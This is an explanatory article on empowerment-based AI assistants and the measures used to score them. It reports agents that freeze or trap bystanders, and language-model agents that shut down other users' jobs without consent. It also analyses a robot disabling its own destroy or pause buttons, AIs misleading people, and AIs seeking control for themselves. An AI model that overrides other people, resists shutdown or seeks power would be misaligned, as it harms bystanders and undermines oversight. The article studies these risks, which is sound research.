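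- An assistant that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, could not pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode.
- One that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stood in it. This did not happen in every training run.
- One that could move any box left the bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never needed to go there.
- One that could freeze people did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

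Whether the trapped bystander counts as disempowered depends on the baseline. A random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, so leaving it alone counts as disempowerment by that comparison. The bystander loses nothing if the baseline is an assistant that does nothing.

Freezing explains most of the difference in the last row of the table. The researchers suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less to gain from freezing. If this explanation is right, the empowering assistant's better record came partly from how the program estimated empowerment, and an assistant with a more accurate model of other people might behave differently.

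An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The study tested this in 110 layouts where people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, far more than in the random layouts. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less. People who buy an assistant may not accept that. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

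Language-model agents can also harm each other's users, even without an empowerment objective. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave 4 to 16 researchers one agent each and a shared overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. Agents based on GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max shut down or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Claude Opus 5 never did. A single agent serving everyone completed more valuable work than a team of Claude agents with one per person. Episodes with interference usually scored higher than others of the same scenario, so a measure of total output would not have revealed the problem.

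### Measuring goals instead of influence

Individual power avoids the switchboard problem because it depends on the chance that a person would attain each goal on a list. If the goals are the four rooms, individual power is 2 bits with the doors on and has no finite value with the switches on, because the person can't attain any of the goals. Swapping the wires on the red and blue buttons also reduces individual power, provided the assistant's model of the person correctly predicts which button they will press.

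Heitzig and Potham tested an earlier version in a small grid where a person could not open a locked door. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. AvE and ESR had already succeeded in similar grids, so the main advantage of individual power is still theoretical.

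The measure also extends to several people. Heitzig and Potham combine their individual power into

total power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × individual power), summed over people,

where ξ sets how strongly the robot protects those with the least power. The 2025 paper uses ξ = 1. Suppose two people each have two reliable options, or 1 bit. The sum is ½ + ½ = 1. If the robot takes away one person's last choice, that person contributes 1 to the sum on their own, so total power falls no matter how much the other gains.

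This protection fails with three people. The sum starts at 1.5. If one person loses their last choice and the other two go from two options to eight, the sum becomes 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so total power rises and the robot approves of the change. In general, ξ protects a person's last choice against gains to as many as 2^ξ − 1 others. Protecting it against gains to a million people requires a ξ of about 20.

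The robot needs a model of how the world works, in addition to the list of goals and the model of how people pursue them. If the model of people is wrong, the robot may protect abilities they don't have or miss ones they have. The proofs cover finite worlds that never return to an earlier state.

Modelling people's mistakes does have a benefit. An assistant that maximises empowerment would offer as many options as possible, whereas individual power falls once there are too many for the person to choose well. If the person picks the right item with probability proportional to e^β and each wrong one with probability proportional to 1, the best number of options is about

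(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1),

where ζ is the weight on reliable success. With β = 3 and the suggested ζ = 2, this is 19. Individual power is then 2.4 bits, compared with 1.5 bits for a menu of 100 items. But someone choosing from the menu of 19 gets what they want only 53 per cent of the time. Raising ζ to 3 reduces the menu to nine or ten items and increases the success rate to about 70 per cent. The suggested setting may therefore still overwhelm people.

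A robot could also raise individual power without helping anyone. The list of goals is a weakness, because splitting one goal into many similar ones gives it more weight. Heitzig and Potham suggest letting the world model determine the list, for instance by treating every possible state as a goal. In the world with the switchboard, this would bring back the original failure. A person can reach 64 switch patterns but only five places, so individual power would be 6 bits with the switches on and 2.3 bits with the doors on. To avoid this, somebody has to decide to count rooms as goals and exclude switch patterns.

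Heitzig and Potham list other weaknesses in their own approach. Training might produce a "convenient" model of the world in which people appear more capable than they are. A robot might mislead people about how others will behave if the false belief helped them cooperate. It might also do research that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping.

An empowering assistant might also resist being switched off, because people would lose its help. The paper analyses a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most settings, it disables the destroy button, because destruction is permanent, but leaves the pause button working. However, if its help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it leaves the pause button working only if the chance that the person presses it at any step is below about one in eleven. A robot that believes it is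 more useful is less willing to be paused. The paper recommends that independent testers try to make the whole approach fail.

### An AI that empowers itself

The objective of each of these assistants includes at least one person's power. The objective of an AI that maximised its own empowerment would include no person's power, so everyone it affected would be a bystander, including its owner. Some of the results about assistants can be proved for such an AI, but others apply only by analogy.

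The theorem about bystanders also applies when the AI itself benefits instead of a person, because the proof uses the bystander's losses and gains but not the size of the user's gain. If the AI often takes actions that reduce someone's empowerment, and its other behaviour does not make up for this, that person ends up with less empowerment. The theorem does not establish how often the AI would take such actions.

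The lack of an upper limit on useful control also carries over to assistants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that an agent pursuing one of N goals needs at most log₂ N bits of influence, however much is available. For 1,000 goals, that is about 10 bits. But an agent that maximises potential empowerment gains from further control even when none of its possible tasks would use it. Ten more independent switches add 10 bits, however many it already has.

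A designer can limit the control an agent seeks by restricting which outcomes count. For example, an agent with 16 possible sensor readings can have at most 4 bits of empowerment. An agent rewarded only for control over a ball has no direct reason to control people, but it might have an indirect one if people could take the ball away. Protecting even 4 bits for a long time could give an agent reason to interfere a great deal with people. This last point is an inference that no experiment described here tests.

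Whether an AI would gain by reducing people's influence depends on how their actions affect its own. Suppose an AI and a person each control one switch of Capdepuy's lamp, which is on when the two switches differ. The AI can have full control of this lamp only if the person has none. It could get that control by disconnecting the person's switch, or by watching how the person sets it before setting its own. In the second case, the person's switch still works, but the person no longer influences whether the lamp is on.

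In most of the world, unlike with this lamp, one agent can gain control without taking it from another. Two people can both gain from a new road, for example. An AI might also depend on people to repair it or supply electricity. It would then benefit from keeping them capable, and would benefit more if they were also predictable and responsive to its requests. How much of an AI's control would come from reducing people's control is therefore an empirical question.

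The evidence is limited and mixed. Two earlier results fit the concern. Krakovna and colleagues' agent took a person's food, though it was protecting its ability to complete a list of future tasks rather than its channel capacity. Salge and colleagues' simulated builders usually left agents with other bodies less empowered. In Disempower-Grid, however, the assistant that maximised empowerment had little incentive to freeze the bystander.

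Shutdown is a simpler case, because destruction would end all of an AI's later empowerment. In the two-button example, a working pause button adds 1 bit to the person's power and both buttons together add 2, which gives the robot some reason not to disable them. An AI that counted only its own empowerment would have no such reason. It might still accept a pause, but only for its own sake, if resisting would lead to something worse. Heitzig and Potham did not analyse this version, so this conclusion is an inference from their example.

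Researchers could use Disempower-Grid to test the main inference. They would keep the layouts but reward the assistant for its own empowerment instead of the user's, then measure what happens to both people. They could also compare an assistant that assumes people move at random with one that predicts their behaviour accurately, to see whether the apparent restraint about freezing persists in the second.
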